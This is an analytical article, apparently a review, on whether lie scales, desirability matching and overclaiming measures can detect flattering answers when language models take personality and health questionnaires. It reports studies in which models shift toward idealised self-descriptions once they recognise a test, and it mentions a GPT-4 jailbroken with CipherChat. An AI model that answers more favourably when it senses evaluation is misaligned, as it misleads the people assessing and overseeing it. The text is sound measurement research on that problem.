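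The self-esteem questionnaire that Speed used, the Coopersmith inventory, has an eight-item lie scale. A person who marks three or more of these items "like me" is supposed to retake the test and try to be more honest. GPT-3.5 marked four on 9 June and three on 10 July. Speed suggests the first result could explain its unusually high self-esteem score that day, but its score on 10 July was unremarkable. The Coopersmith lie scale counts agreement, whereas the MMPI-2's L scale counts denials, so a model that tends to agree with items would look dishonest on the Coopersmith and frank on the MMPI-2.

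Samson, a chatbot built on an "unaligned" version of GPT-3.5 without the usual safeguards, scored 0 on impression management and very high on narcissism and psychopathy. Under dichotomous scoring, a 0 shows only that Samson gave no strongly favourable answers. Someone who rates every item 4 out of 7 also scores 0, without admitting any faults. The scores therefore don't establish that safety training had created the impression management or that removing it revealed a nastier character. Samson also couldn't give reasonable answers to the logic problems in the same study, so it may have differed from the standard model in more than its safeguards. Speed says that more data would be needed to tell a real relationship from chance.

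### Agreement with opposite statements

GPT-3.5's habit of agreeing was not confined to the MMPI-2 or to Speed's prompt. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave a 50-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, a model from Meta, and compared the answers with those of about a million people who had taken it online. They first reversed the ratings on items that describe the opposite of a trait, and then calculated:

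Agree bias = average rating on items that describe the trait − average reversed rating on items that describe its opposite

Suppose a respondent rates both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted" 4 out of 5. The second rating becomes 2 after reversal, so the agree bias is 4 − 2 = 2. A consistent extravert who rates the statements 4 and 2 has a bias of 0, and a respondent who rates everything 5 has a bias of 4.

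People averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5, significantly higher than the human scores. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89 per cent of people but within the normal human range.

Sühr and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the cause, because the people who rate a model's answers may prefer a model that agrees with them. They did not compare the models with their base versions to test this. If they are right, post-training could produce both the flattering answers that raise an L score and the acquiescence that lowers it.

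On a balanced questionnaire, a tester can estimate the bias toward agreeing and correct for it. The L scale has no reversed items, so the tester would have to write some, such as "I never want to swear".

### High scores on the Eysenck lie scale

The clearest examples of high lie scores come from the revised Eysenck Personality Questionnaire, which has 100 yes-or-no questions, including a 21-item lie scale. *Who is ChatGPT?* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) included the questionnaire in PsychoBench, a collection of 13 psychological scales for testing language models. The prompt described each model as a helpful assistant that could reply only with numbers, and did not ask it to pretend to be human.

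Huang, Wang and Li, in *On the Humanity of Conversational AI*, give the average scores over ten runs, with the items in a different order each time. The table below also includes two Big Five traits and psychopathy, which they measured with separate questionnaires:

| Respondent | Lie score (0–21) | Agreeableness (1–5) | Neuroticism (1–5) | Psychopathy (1–9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 18.0 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
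| text-davinci-003 | 17.8 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4, jailbroken | 17.5 | 3.9 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 14.0 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 13.7 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.6 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| People | about 7 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

The human lie scores have a standard deviation of about 4, so GPT-4 was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. On human norms, that is a T score of about 75, high enough to make a psychologist doubt a person's other answers. GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, also had the most favourable trait profiles, as we would expect if the lie scale were detecting a general tendency to choose flattering answers.

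The jailbroken version of GPT-4 doesn't fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues used CipherChat to get around the model's safety training. The jailbroken model's agreeableness fell by more than one human standard deviation, and its psychopathy score rose well above the human average, but its lie score fell by only half a point. If the lie scale had been measuring whatever made GPT-4's profile so favourable, the lie score should have dropped along with it. A tester who relied on that score would have concluded that the model was presenting an idealized image of itself, even though it described itself as callous.

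GPT-4's lie scores had a standard deviation of 4.4 across the ten runs, about as large as the variation between people. Reordering the questions may account for some of GPT-4's variation. A tester who gave it the questionnaire only once could have got a much less alarming result.

GPT-3.5's score of 9.6 is the least suspicious of the six, but acquiescence may have lowered it. On the Eysenck questionnaire, where "yes" answers count towards neuroticism, the model scored 21.8 out of 24. On the Big Five questionnaire, which has items worded in both directions, its neuroticism was below the human average. The simplest explanation is that it said "yes" too often on the Eysenck questionnaire. If it also said "yes" to questions about common faults, its lie score would have been lower as a result.

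### Average scores on the BIMI

A different desirability scale gave much less extreme results. In *Personality testing of Large Language Models*, Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić (2023) used the BIMI, which scores agentic and communal claims separately. They tested GPT-3 in December 2022 and six newer models in June 2024, twice each, five days apart. They told the models to pretend to be human, while the human norms came from people answering honestly.

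Bodroža and colleagues expected the models to score above average on both halves. They counted a score as high only if it was more than one standard deviation above the human average. By that rule, Llama 3 scored high on both halves, GPT-4o scored high on agentic claims, and the other five models were average. Most models nevertheless described themselves as unusually agreeable, conscientious or honest. Because most models scored average on communal impression management, Bodroža and colleagues conclude that there was no strong response bias of this kind and that the high scores on prosocial traits "could be considered as true".

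This conclusion is too strong, because judging the models one at a time hides a small but fairly consistent tendency to score above the human average. Six of the seven did so on communal claims, and the mean for all seven was about half a standard deviation above the human average on both communal and agentic claims. GPT-4o's communal score was 0.85 standard deviations above average, just short of the cut-off.

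An average score wouldn't show that the trait scores were accurate. In people, honesty tends to go with higher impression management scores. On another questionnaire, GPT-4o rated its own honesty about 1.7 standard deviations above the human average. If it were really that honest, we would expect a high communal score, so an average one is at least as puzzling as it would be if GPT-4o were exaggerating.

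The models also differed in how stable their answers were. On communal claims, Llama 3 gave almost identical ratings five days apart, while the agreement between Mixtral's two sets of ratings was close to zero. This difference isn't visible in a single average, and Mixtral's communal score is a poor predictor of how it would answer next time.

### Comparing models with people or with each other

The largest set of L and K scores comes from *MindShift* (Vasiliuk, Abdullaeva et al., 2025), which adapted the MMPI-2 for language models. Each prompt briefly described an invented person, for instance a vegetarian who likes swimming and has just started a job in advertising. The model then had to complete a sentence about whether a test statement was true or false for that person, rather than for itself. The study used 100 such personas and presented each statement separately, so that one answer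 couldn't influence the next.

They then converted the raw scores to T scores using the answers of 41 language models instead of human norms, because the average scores of people and models differ fundamentally. But if all the models give inflated answers, inflated scores will look normal when compared with norms based on those models.

Ignoring random error, we can write a model's raw score as x = t + B + d. Here t is the score it would get without any bias, B is a bias that all the models share, and d is any further bias of its own. The average for the whole group is then:

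M = (average t) + B + (average d)

The T score depends on x − M, so B cancels out. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the standard deviation either. For example, suppose people claim an average of 4 of the 15 uncommon virtues on L and models claim an average of 11, both with a standard deviation of 2. A model that claims 11 has a T score of 85 on human norms but 50, the average, on model norms.

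Model norms can still show that one model's answers are more flattering than those of its peers. This would help identify a developer who had pushed favourable answers further than everyone else, but it would not reveal a distortion that every developer's training produces. The norms also include answers from models that Vasiliuk and colleagues had prompted to adopt anxious, hostile or dishonest personas, so a T score of 50 is not the average for a model describing an ordinary person.

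Human norms would keep the shared bias visible, but they are suitable only if the test works the same way for people and models. Psychologists call this measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of a trait tend to give the same answers, whichever group they belong to. Sühr and colleagues checked this with another Big Five questionnaire. People's answers formed five clear groups of items, one for each trait, but the models' answers did not. A model's T score of 75 on human norms therefore shows that its answers would be very unusual coming from a person, but not that the model has as much of the underlying tendency as a person with that score.

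Sühr and colleagues also warn against treating internal consistency as proof that a test works. Llama 2's answers had Cronbach's alphas of .85 and .94 in two versions of their experiment but fitted the five-trait model badly. Vasiliuk and colleagues cite alphas of around .8 to support using the MMPI-2 with models. On a scale like L, where every item scores in the same direction, differences in how often respondents answer "true" can alone produce a high alpha.

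### Does post-training raise L and K?

One comparison avoids the problem of shared bias. When a base model and its post-trained version use the same norms, the conversion subtracts the same average from both, so the difference between them still shows any bias that post-training added. Vasiliuk and colleagues report T scores for these pairs, using personas without any added psychological traits:

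| Model | L, base | L, post-trained | K, base | K, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 46 | 62 | 46 | 62 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 38 | 54 | 39 | 52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 54 | 67 | 51 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42 | 52 | 39 | 54 |
| Llama 3 8B | 54 | 57 | 53 | 58 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 66 | 59 | 62 | 58 |
| Gemma 7B | 51 | 42 | 47 | 42 |
| Falcon 7B | 54 | 38 | 48 | 36 |

L and K rose in five pairs and fell in three. The post-trained Falcon model answered "true" 96 per cent of the time, so Vasiliuk and colleagues treated its profile as invalid. A model that answered "true" at that rate regardless of item content would be expected to have a raw score of 0.6 on L and 2.1 on K, which is consistent with Falcon's low T scores. Without Falcon, L rose by an average of 6 points and K by nearly 8.

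Higher L and K scores after post-training could mean that models describe people in a more idealized way, or only that they are less inclined to answer "true" regardless of content. Either change would also lower scores on scales where "true" means admitting a problem. Qwen2.5's results fit both explanations. Its L score rose from 38 to 54, while depression fell from 58 to 44 and anger from 59 to 45. TRIN scores from before and after post-training could help separate the two explanations, because only a drop in acquiescence should make a model less likely to agree with both of two opposite statements.

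Even if the rise reflects more flattering descriptions, the people described are invented. A post-trained model may portray a vegetarian swimmer as more virtuous than its base version does, without describing itself as more virtuous.

VRIN, the check for random answering, worked better. Scales were more reliable for models with VRIN scores below 80, the usual human limit, than for models above it, though reliability began to fall at about 60. Some relationship was inevitable because VRIN and Cronbach's alpha both depend on whether a respondent answers related items consistently. Still, VRIN could help testers identify answers they shouldn't interpret at all.

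### Defensiveness, long answers and falsehoods

Vasiliuk and colleagues also compared the models' scores on K, which they call the Defensiveness scale, with their behavior on other tasks. Models with higher K scores gave longer answers on two question-answering benchmarks, with correlations of .74 and .81. The lowest-scoring models tended to give only the answer, while higher-scoring models often explained their reasoning.

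The reported p-values imply that only about 11 models were involved. Post-training could also explain the link between K and length without any defensiveness, since it teaches models to explain their answers and was associated with a higher K score in most of the pairs above. Testing whether K still predicts length among models with similar post-training would help settle this.

Within the Mistral family, K correlated −.89 with scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that measures how often models repeat falsehoods, so models with higher K tended to repeat more of them. K correlated almost as strongly, at −.86, with average performance across several benchmarks, so it may have been higher because the models were weaker, not because they were more willing in general to say untrue things. Judging by the p-values, the sample was about a dozen models, all from one family. The correlations also come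 from a search across many scales and benchmarks, which tends to produce some strong results by chance. TruthfulQA asks about the world, so a model could do well on it and still describe its own conduct inaccurately.

The most recent models in *MindShift* are versions of Llama and Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. The Llama version scored 62 on L and 59 on K, and the Qwen version scored 53 and 51, a difference of almost a standard deviation despite their shared training source. These results don't support assuming a typical lie score for reasoning models, or for the more capable models that followed them.

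### Statements that don't apply to a model

A language model can truthfully deny some of the misconduct described in lie-scale items because it doesn't drive or hold a job. It has never broken the speed limit or taken sick leave without being ill, but if it says so, the BIDR counts those answers as impression management.

A few such items can raise a model's score considerably. Suppose nine of the 20 impression management items describe acts that require a body, a car or a job. A model that firmly and truthfully denies all nine gets 9 points with dichotomous scoring. Students who answered honestly in Paulhus, Bruce and Trapnell's experiment averaged 5.3, so the model would already look unusually virtuous. It would need only five more points to reach 14, the best cut-off for detecting fakers in the study by Vispoel and colleagues. This might also help explain why jailbreaking barely changed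 GPT-4's lie score, since the model hasn't committed these acts whether or not its safety training is working.

Other items have no clear answer. One item on the Coopersmith inventory is about whether respondents have ever wished they were not male, or not female. Speed had to ask GPT-3.5 which gender its pretend self was before she could use the item, and its answer varied between occasions. To score the MMPI-2, she had to enter a sex and a date of birth, so she registered the model as a man born in 2001. She dropped other questionnaires because they were about physical risks, experiences at school or interactions within groups.

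Other items describe things a model can do. A chatbot can be courteous to a disagreeable user or pass on gossip about a public figure, and a tester can check its conversations to see whether it does. A model's flattering answer to these items can be false in much the same way as a person's.

Asking a model to pretend to be human changes what its answers are about, even though it seems to make every item applicable. If GPT-3.5 was describing a character with positive traits, its high impression management score was accurate for that character, and there was no lie for the scale to detect. When Speed asked for a persona with negative traits instead, the model's Big Five profile became much less favourable. The scores depended on which character she requested and did not show which, if either, resembled the model's ordinary conduct.

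Pretending may also make the answers less stable. Bodroža and colleagues found that most models gave more consistent answers over repeated testing to a questionnaire of general self-descriptions than to one about specific experiences, such as cleaning an office or visiting an art gallery. They suggest that the specific items may have required more improvisation.

A tester could instead let the model answer as an AI and remove the items that don't apply. The published human norms would no longer fit, because they describe scores on the full scale. The tester would need to calculate new norms for the remaining items from the human answers and check that enough items were left to give a reliable score.

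## How far can models shift their trait scores toward the ideal?

A tester can look for flattering answers without lie items by giving a model the same trait questionnaire under two conditions and measuring how much the scores change. If a model rates itself as more conscientious when told that it is taking a personality test, something other than conscientiousness is influencing its answers. The comparison doesn't depend on human norms, and statements that don't apply to a model distort the result less. A chatbot that truthfully denies ever having been late will probably deny it both times, so that answer won't affect the difference between the scores.

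### One question or twenty

Aadesh Salecha and colleagues used this approach in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*. They gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of varying size, starting a new session for each batch so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers. A single statement gives a model little evidence that it is taking a personality test, but twenty make this fairly obvious.

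GPT-4's scores moved in the favourable direction on all five traits:

| Trait | Score with 1 question per prompt (1–5) | Score with 20 questions per prompt (1–5) | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 (downwards) |

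In the Stanford HAI interview *Large Language Models Just Want To Be Liked* (2025), Salecha compares this shift to talking to an average person who is suddenly in the 90th percentile for extraversion. The 90th percentile is slightly too high for extraversion, since a rise of 0.89 standard deviations takes an average person to about the 81st, but it is about right for agreeableness.

The other models shifted in the same direction by different amounts. These are the average shifts when the batch grew from one question to ten:

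| Model | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.62 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.48 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.37 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.29 |
| Llama 2 | 0.18 |

Among models from the same company, the newer or larger one always shifted more. Paraphrasing the items, changing their order and varying the randomness of the models' output made little difference to the effect.

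### Did recognizing the test cause the shift?

Salecha and colleagues think the models gave answers closer to the ideal because they recognized that they were being evaluated. Given five random items, PaLM 2 recognized a personality survey 55 per cent of the time and GPT-3.5 45 per cent, compared with more than 90 per cent for GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3. The two models with the largest shifts are among these last three, but the relationship is loose, since GPT-3.5 recognized the survey less often than PaLM 2 and shifted more.

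In a second test, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five survey but still showed it only one question at a time. Its scores moved about as far as when it saw five questions together without being told about the survey. This is better evidence because the prompt was only a few words longer, so its length can't explain the shift. It remains unclear whether the model responded to the prospect of being evaluated or to the words "Big Five", which probably appear in its training data near many descriptions of well-adjusted people. A tester could separate these explanations by describing the same items as, for example, a vocabulary exercise about the Big Five.

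Newer models are much more accurate about how these tests are scored. Han, Song and colleagues asked 21 models to state how many points each answer option earns, including on reverse-scored items. GPT-5's average error was 0.01 points, compared with 1.6 for random guessing on a five-point scale. They then gave each model an item and a target score (the lowest, middle or highest possible) and told it to choose the answer that would earn that score. The average error was 0.10 points for GPT-5 and 0.45 across all 21 models, compared with 1.73 for random guessing on a five-point scale.

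Knowing the scoring key and using it were partly separate abilities. The largest Qwen3 model was off by 1.06 points when stating the key, but missed the target scores by only 0.12. A model may therefore be able to produce a chosen profile even if it does badly when questioned about the test. The models in these experiments were asked to produce the profiles, so the results don't show that any model does so unprompted.

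The researchers also disagree somewhat about where the behaviour comes from. In the Stanford HAI interview, Johannes Eichstaedt, one of Salecha's co-authors, suggests that models learned it from human text and from post-training on human feedback, although nobody trained them to answer personality surveys this way. Salecha finds it hard to trace the effect to one stage of training and suspects the choice of training data. Measuring the shift in both base models and their post-trained versions would test this directly.

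### Agreement and middling answers

Acquiescence could produce a similar shift if models agree more readily when they see more statements. Salecha and colleagues checked this by rewriting the questionnaire in two versions. Agreement always raised the trait score in one and always lowered it in the other, which used negated statements.

GPT-4's average shift was 1.15 human standard deviations in the first version and 0.54 in the second. If acquiescence alone explained the shift, scores in the second version would have moved the opposite way. If acquiescence were only part of the explanation, the original questionnaire, which mixes both kinds of item, should have produced a shift between the two. Its shift was 1.22, about the same as in the first version. The smaller shift in the second version may therefore have another cause, such as trouble with negated statements.

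When GPT-4 was given one question at a time, its scores were mostly close to 3, the middle of the scale. A model with nothing else to go on might choose the middle option by default, so these scores may not be a frank self-description that the longer prompt then distorted.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, extended the design to health questionnaires and discusses this problem. He told GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini to answer as a random member of the public, with the items either in separate sessions or all together, and ran each combination 100 times. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were significantly healthier when the items appeared together. The table gives the range of the four models' average scores, with the averages from published surveys of people:

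| Questionnaire | Items shown separately | Items shown together | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD-7 (anxiety, 0–21) | 13.0–15.8 | 7.6–10.1 | about 3 |
| PHQ-9 (depression, 0–27) | 13.5–17.5 | 5.6–11.2 | about 3 |
| AUDIT (harmful drinking) | 2.5–13.1 | 2.7–10.3 | 3.8 |
| FANTASTIC (healthy lifestyle, up to 100) | 59.6–64.4 | 70.8–75.2 | 73.9 |

Middling answers can't fully explain these results. On the drinking questionnaire, which is scored from 0 to 40, all four models averaged well below the midpoint of 20 when given the items separately. Contrary to the general pattern, GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when given the items together.

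Another possible explanation is that a complete questionnaire helps a model imitate an ordinary person. Most people are neither depressed nor very anxious, so a more realistic answer is also a healthier one. In 15 of the 16 comparisons, the score moved closer to the human average when the items appeared together. Even then, every model described someone considerably more anxious than most people. O'Malley treats the human averages only as rough reference points because they come from particular populations. He also acknowledges that his design can't isolate the effect of recognizing a test.

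Better imitation of people is a less likely explanation for the change in GPT-4's Big Five scores, because most of them moved past the human average. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* gives human averages of 3.66 for agreeableness and 3.04 for neuroticism on another Big Five questionnaire with a five-point scale. GPT-4 was close to both when it saw one question at a time. When it saw twenty at a time, its agreeableness rose to 4.41 and its neuroticism fell to 2.02. The two questionnaires differ, so the comparison is approximate, but the flattering shift is too large to be explained by more human-like answers.

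### Telling models to look good

In December 2025, Okada and colleagues ran an instructed-faking experiment, in which they explicitly asked models for flattering answers. They tested three versions each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, all released that year.

The models answered as 50 invented people rather than as themselves. The researchers first drew each person's Big Five scores at random, with the traits correlated as they are in human populations. They then turned each score into a sentence of adjectives, with words such as "extremely" or "a bit" to show how strongly the trait applied. One prompt told the model to present the person as they really are, and another to present them "in the best possible light".

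The researchers estimated the trait scores with item response theory, which models the chance of each answer from the respondent's trait level and the properties of the item. For ratings from 1 to 7, the formula is:

P(rating of k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−(aθ − κ))

θ is the trait level, a is how strongly the item depends on the trait, and κ is the threshold for a rating of k. If a is 1.5 and the threshold for a rating of 6 is 1, a respondent with an average trait level (θ = 0) has a 27 per cent chance of giving a 6 or 7, and one a standard deviation higher has a 62 per cent chance. A computer estimates the most plausible trait levels from all the answers, which puts the honest and flattering answers on the same scale.

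For each model and trait, Okada and colleagues subtracted the honest score from the flattering one for every persona, then calculated:

d_z = average shift / standard deviation of the shifts

The sign for neuroticism is reversed, so a positive value always means a more favourable profile. The effect size, d_z, depends on how uniform the shifts are as well as how large. If four personas' scores rise by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, d_z is about 6. If they rise by 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.0, the average rise is the same, but d_z is about 1. The d_z values are therefore not comparable with the shifts in the batch experiment, which are given in human standard deviations.

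With ordinary ratings, all 45 shifts (nine models times five traits) were positive and statistically significant. Okada and colleagues describe them as similar in size to the shifts seen when people are instructed to fake, but warn that the human studies used different questionnaires and scoring methods.

A large shift toward the ideal partly reflects the model's ability to follow instructions. A model that describes itself accurately when told to be honest and favorably when told to look good has followed both instructions. The shift shows that self-ratings don't prevent a model from making itself look good, but it doesn't show how much the model's ordinary answers are inflated.

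### Thirty matched pairs

In a forced-choice format, the respondent compares two statements instead of rating each one alone. If one statement is much more flattering than the other, a faker can choose that one. Test developers therefore try to pair statements that sound equally desirable but measure different traits.

Okada and colleagues started with 98 Big Five statements. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how desirable each characteristic is in an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable), 30 times each, and averaged the 60 ratings. An optimization program then chose 30 pairs in two steps:

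1. It found the smallest possible value for the worst mismatch in any pair.
2. Among the selections that achieved this, it minimized the total of the squared mismatches.

The program could use each statement only once and had to pair statements about different traits. It also had to use every trait 12 times and every combination of two traits three times. The largest mismatch was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03.

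In one pair, "Get chores done right away" measures conscientiousness and "Make friends easily" measures extraversion. Both have a desirability of 8.07. The respondent compares them on a scale from 1 (the left statement is much more accurate) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate). A model answering in a socially desirable way would rate both statements highly if they appeared separately, but neither is the obviously better choice when they appear side by side.

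With these pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The other 41 were not necessarily zero. With 50 personas and a correction for the number of tests, a shift needed a d_z of roughly 0.5 to count as significant, while Okada and colleagues regard anything above 0.2 as more than negligible. They report that some models still shifted noticeably.

Other experiments suggest that forced choice makes faking harder. Hogrefe's *Faking Personality Assessment*, a white paper from a test publisher, describes two 2024 studies in which Phillips and Robie gave models a job description and asked for ideal answers. The models often produced better profiles than people who were trying to fake, but forced-choice tests hindered both. Hogrefe also reports a later study in which warning ChatGPT about faking detection hardly changed its score on an impression management scale.

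A job description can make matched statements unequally desirable, though. Doing chores promptly and making friends easily may be equally desirable in general, but an applicant for a sales job has a good reason to choose the second.

### Who decides what is desirable?

The desirability ratings came from two language models that also took the test. Okada and colleagues checked these ratings by having both models rate 100 adjectives that humans had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated at .95 with the human ratings.

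A correlation of .95 is high, but the statements are matched much more closely than the check can support. The ratings of the 60 chosen statements have a standard deviation of about 3 points. If the models' ratings of statements also correlate .95 with human ratings, a typical error would be 3 × √(1 − .95²), or a little over 0.9 points. Human raters could easily rate two statements a point apart when the models rate them the same. The check also used single adjectives, which may be easier to rate than whole statements.

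This may matter less for testing models. A model trying to look good presumably relies on what it learned about desirability in training, so ratings from models could be more relevant than ratings from people. The ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed almost perfectly (r = .99), but no Claude model supplied ratings, so this agreement may not extend to the three Claude models in the experiment. Matching statements by model ratings would be less suitable for comparing models with people, who might find one statement in a pair clearly more attractive.

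### What the pairs leave out

Forced choice makes scoring harder. If every choice simply gave a point to one trait, each respondent would share out the same 30 points, and nobody could score high on everything. Okada and colleagues avoid this with a Thurstonian model, which treats each answer as a comparison between the appeal of two statements:

η = (a_R θ_R − a_L θ_L) / √2

The subscripts refer to the right-hand and left-hand statements, and a higher η makes the respondent more likely to favour the right-hand one. a is negative for statements that describe the opposite of a trait. In principle, this can recover how high someone is on each trait, as well as which traits are highest.

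In practice, matching the statements on desirability makes the overall level hard to recover. In all 30 pairs, both statements describe the favourable end of their traits or both describe the unfavourable end, if we count calm as the favourable end of neuroticism. Suppose a persona is average on conscientiousness and extraversion, and a is 1.5 for both statements in the chores-and-friends pair. Then η is 0. If the model presents the persona as one standard deviation better on both traits, η is (1.5 − 1.5) / √2, which is still 0, so the expected answer does not change. If the values of a were 1.5 and 1.2, η would change by only about 0.2.

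An equal improvement on all five traits would therefore barely show up in the matched-pair test. Faking tends to produce that pattern, since the models raised every trait when they rated statements one at a time. The drop from 45 significant shifts to 4 shows that a model can't easily improve its scores on the matched pairs, but that is partly because the pairs contain little information about how favourable the whole profile is. If post-training made a model better or worse on all five traits by similar amounts, the pairs would largely miss that too.

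To check that the forced-choice format still measures the traits, Okada and colleagues correlated the scores from the honest condition with the profiles they had assigned to the personas. Ratings often recovered the profiles better, but most of the forced-choice correlations were at least .50, which the researchers consider acceptable. A correlation of .50 means the scores account for a quarter of the variation in the assigned traits.

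Those correlations could arise even if the test measured only how each trait compares with the persona's own average. With neuroticism reversed, the five assigned traits have an average correlation of about .31, and each has a variance of 1.

1. The variance of a persona's average across the five traits is (1 + 4 × .31) / 5, or about .45.
2. The remaining variance, which reflects differences from that average, is about .55.
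3. A perfect measure of these differences alone would correlate √.55, or about .74, with the assigned traits.

A correlation between .50 and .74 does not prove that the format can measure a profile's overall level. Comparing a few personas that have good scores on every trait with a few that have poor scores on every trait would test this directly.

The comparison with ratings is also slightly unfair to forced choice, because 60 statements yield 60 ratings but only 30 paired choices. Okada and colleagues suggest ratings when the aim is to recover a persona under honest conditions, and matched pairs when conditions encourage the model to look good. Using matched pairs in that case is sensible for finding which traits stand out, but less so for judging whether the whole profile is too good.

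### When honest answers are already flattering

An honest condition is a useful baseline only if its answers are accurate. In the notation used earlier, ignoring random error, a model's honest score is t + b, where b is now the favourable bias that training has built into its ordinary answers. If the model adds f when told to look good, its flattering score is t + b + f, and the difference between the two scores is only f.

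The lean b cancels out of the difference, although b produces an optimization artifact. Suppose the behavior of two models would justify a conscientiousness score of 3.5 out of 5. The first reports 3.5 when told to be honest and 4.7 when told to look good, a shift of 1.2. The second reports 4.5 and 4.7, a shift of 0.2. A tester who looked only at the shifts would trust the second model more, even though its score under honest instructions is 1 point too high.

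High starting scores make this mistake more likely because they leave less room to rise. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness over 20 runs of a Big Five questionnaire, compared with 3.55 for people. That is about 1.6 human standard deviations above average, and a perfect score would add only another 0.4 standard deviations. The model's agreeableness was also high and its neuroticism low, though its extraversion was close to the human average. Some of these scores may be accurate, but a comparison of honest and fake-good scores would treat them all as accurate.

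The batch experiment has the same limitation, because its baseline is the model's answers to single questions. Llama 2 shifted by only 0.18 standard deviations, but it may have been less inclined to flatter itself, failed to recognize the test, or already given flattering answers to single questions.

When a model is assigned a persona with a known profile, the tester knows what the honest answers should be. Okada and colleagues acknowledge that safety training may partly override the assigned profile. But they measure how well the answers recover the profile with a correlation, which doesn't detect a constant upward shift. If three personas have assigned agreeableness scores of −1, 0 and 1, and the model's answers yield 0, 1 and 2, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every persona scores one standard deviation too high.

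Comparing average scores would reveal a shift toward the ideal only if the scale's zero were set independently of the models' answers. Okada and colleagues estimated their scale from those answers, so a shift shared by all the models would also move the zero. A tester could instead estimate the item thresholds from people's honest answers, then check whether a model playing an average person scores above zero. This would show whether the model idealizes the characters it plays. To find out whether it idealizes itself, the tester would need to replace the assigned profile with a separate measure of the model's conduct.

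## Can questions with verifiable answers replace lie-scale items?

If a question has a known answer, a tester can check a claim directly instead of judging how likely it is to be true. Someone who says he never gossips is probably exaggerating, because few people could say it truthfully. But if he says he is familiar with "cholarine", he must be mistaken or exaggerating, because psychologists made the word up. The tester doesn't need to know how many respondents could truthfully make the claim, which helps with language models because nobody knows how common the virtues on a lie scale are among them. Questions about words also suit a model better than questions about driving or sick leave, because knowing a word doesn't require a body or a job.

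### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Overclaiming means claiming to know things that don't exist. Phillips and Clancy measured it in a 1972 consumer survey by asking people how familiar they were with invented products and other items. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a fuller version, the Over-Claiming Questionnaire. It lists 150 names and terms from ten fields, such as history, physics and popular culture, and respondents rate each from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). In each field, 12 items are real and three, called foils, are invented.

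A claim to know a real item is a hit, and a claim to know a foil is a false alarm. The tester could just count false alarms, but people with more hits often have more false alarms too. Paulhus and colleagues therefore use two indices from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes":

Accuracy = z(H) − z(F)

Bias = (z(H) + z(F)) / 2

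H is the share of real items claimed and F is the share of foils claimed. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(.50) is 0, z(.90) is 1.28 and z(.10) is −1.28. Here are two invented students:

| | Real items claimed | Foils claimed | Accuracy | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 60 of 120 (.50) | 3 of 30 (.10) | 0 − (−1.28) = 1.28 | (0 − 1.28) / 2 = −0.64 |
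| Tom | 108 of 120 (.90) | 15 of 30 (.50) | 1.28 − 0 = 1.28 | (1.28 + 0) / 2 = 0.64 |

Tom claims to know many more real items than Maria, but he is no better at telling them from the foils. His extra hits are what we would expect from someone with Maria's knowledge who says "yes" more readily.

Since the ratings run from 0 to 6, the tester also has to decide which ratings count as a claim. Paulhus and colleagues calculated both indices at all six possible cut-offs and averaged the results. When any rating above 0 counted, their students claimed 44 per cent of the real items and 25 per cent of the foils.

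### How well overclaiming works in people

In a study of 137 students, those with a higher bias index were more narcissistic and scored higher on self-deceptive enhancement. They also rated their intelligence higher than their IQ scores justified. Classmates who had spent seven weeks in discussion groups with them were more likely to say they bragged. The associations were moderate, with standardized coefficients between .25 and .35.

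The index also responds to faking. After answering honestly, 76 students answered again while trying to make the best possible impression, and their bias rose, even though the researchers had warned them that some items didn't exist. In another experiment, with 239 students, a similar warning reduced overclaiming somewhat, but the more narcissistic students still overclaimed more. Coaching may be less of a problem with this index than with a lie scale, because someone who knows that a list contains foils still doesn't know which items they are.

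Franzen and Mader, however, found that phantom questions failed to detect socially desirable responding. This could be because foils attract people with partial knowledge. Paulhus and colleagues acknowledge that "cholarine" might remind a respondent of chlorine, or look like a misprint. They also mention preliminary evidence that the bias index partly reflects a general memory bias unrelated to narcissism. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the answer key why someone made a false claim.

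*Vocabulary overclaiming* raises two further objections. The choice of foils affects how many people claim them, so scores from different lists aren't comparable. The tester also never checks whether respondents know the real items they claim. Tom may know all 108 of his, or half of them may only seem vaguely familiar.

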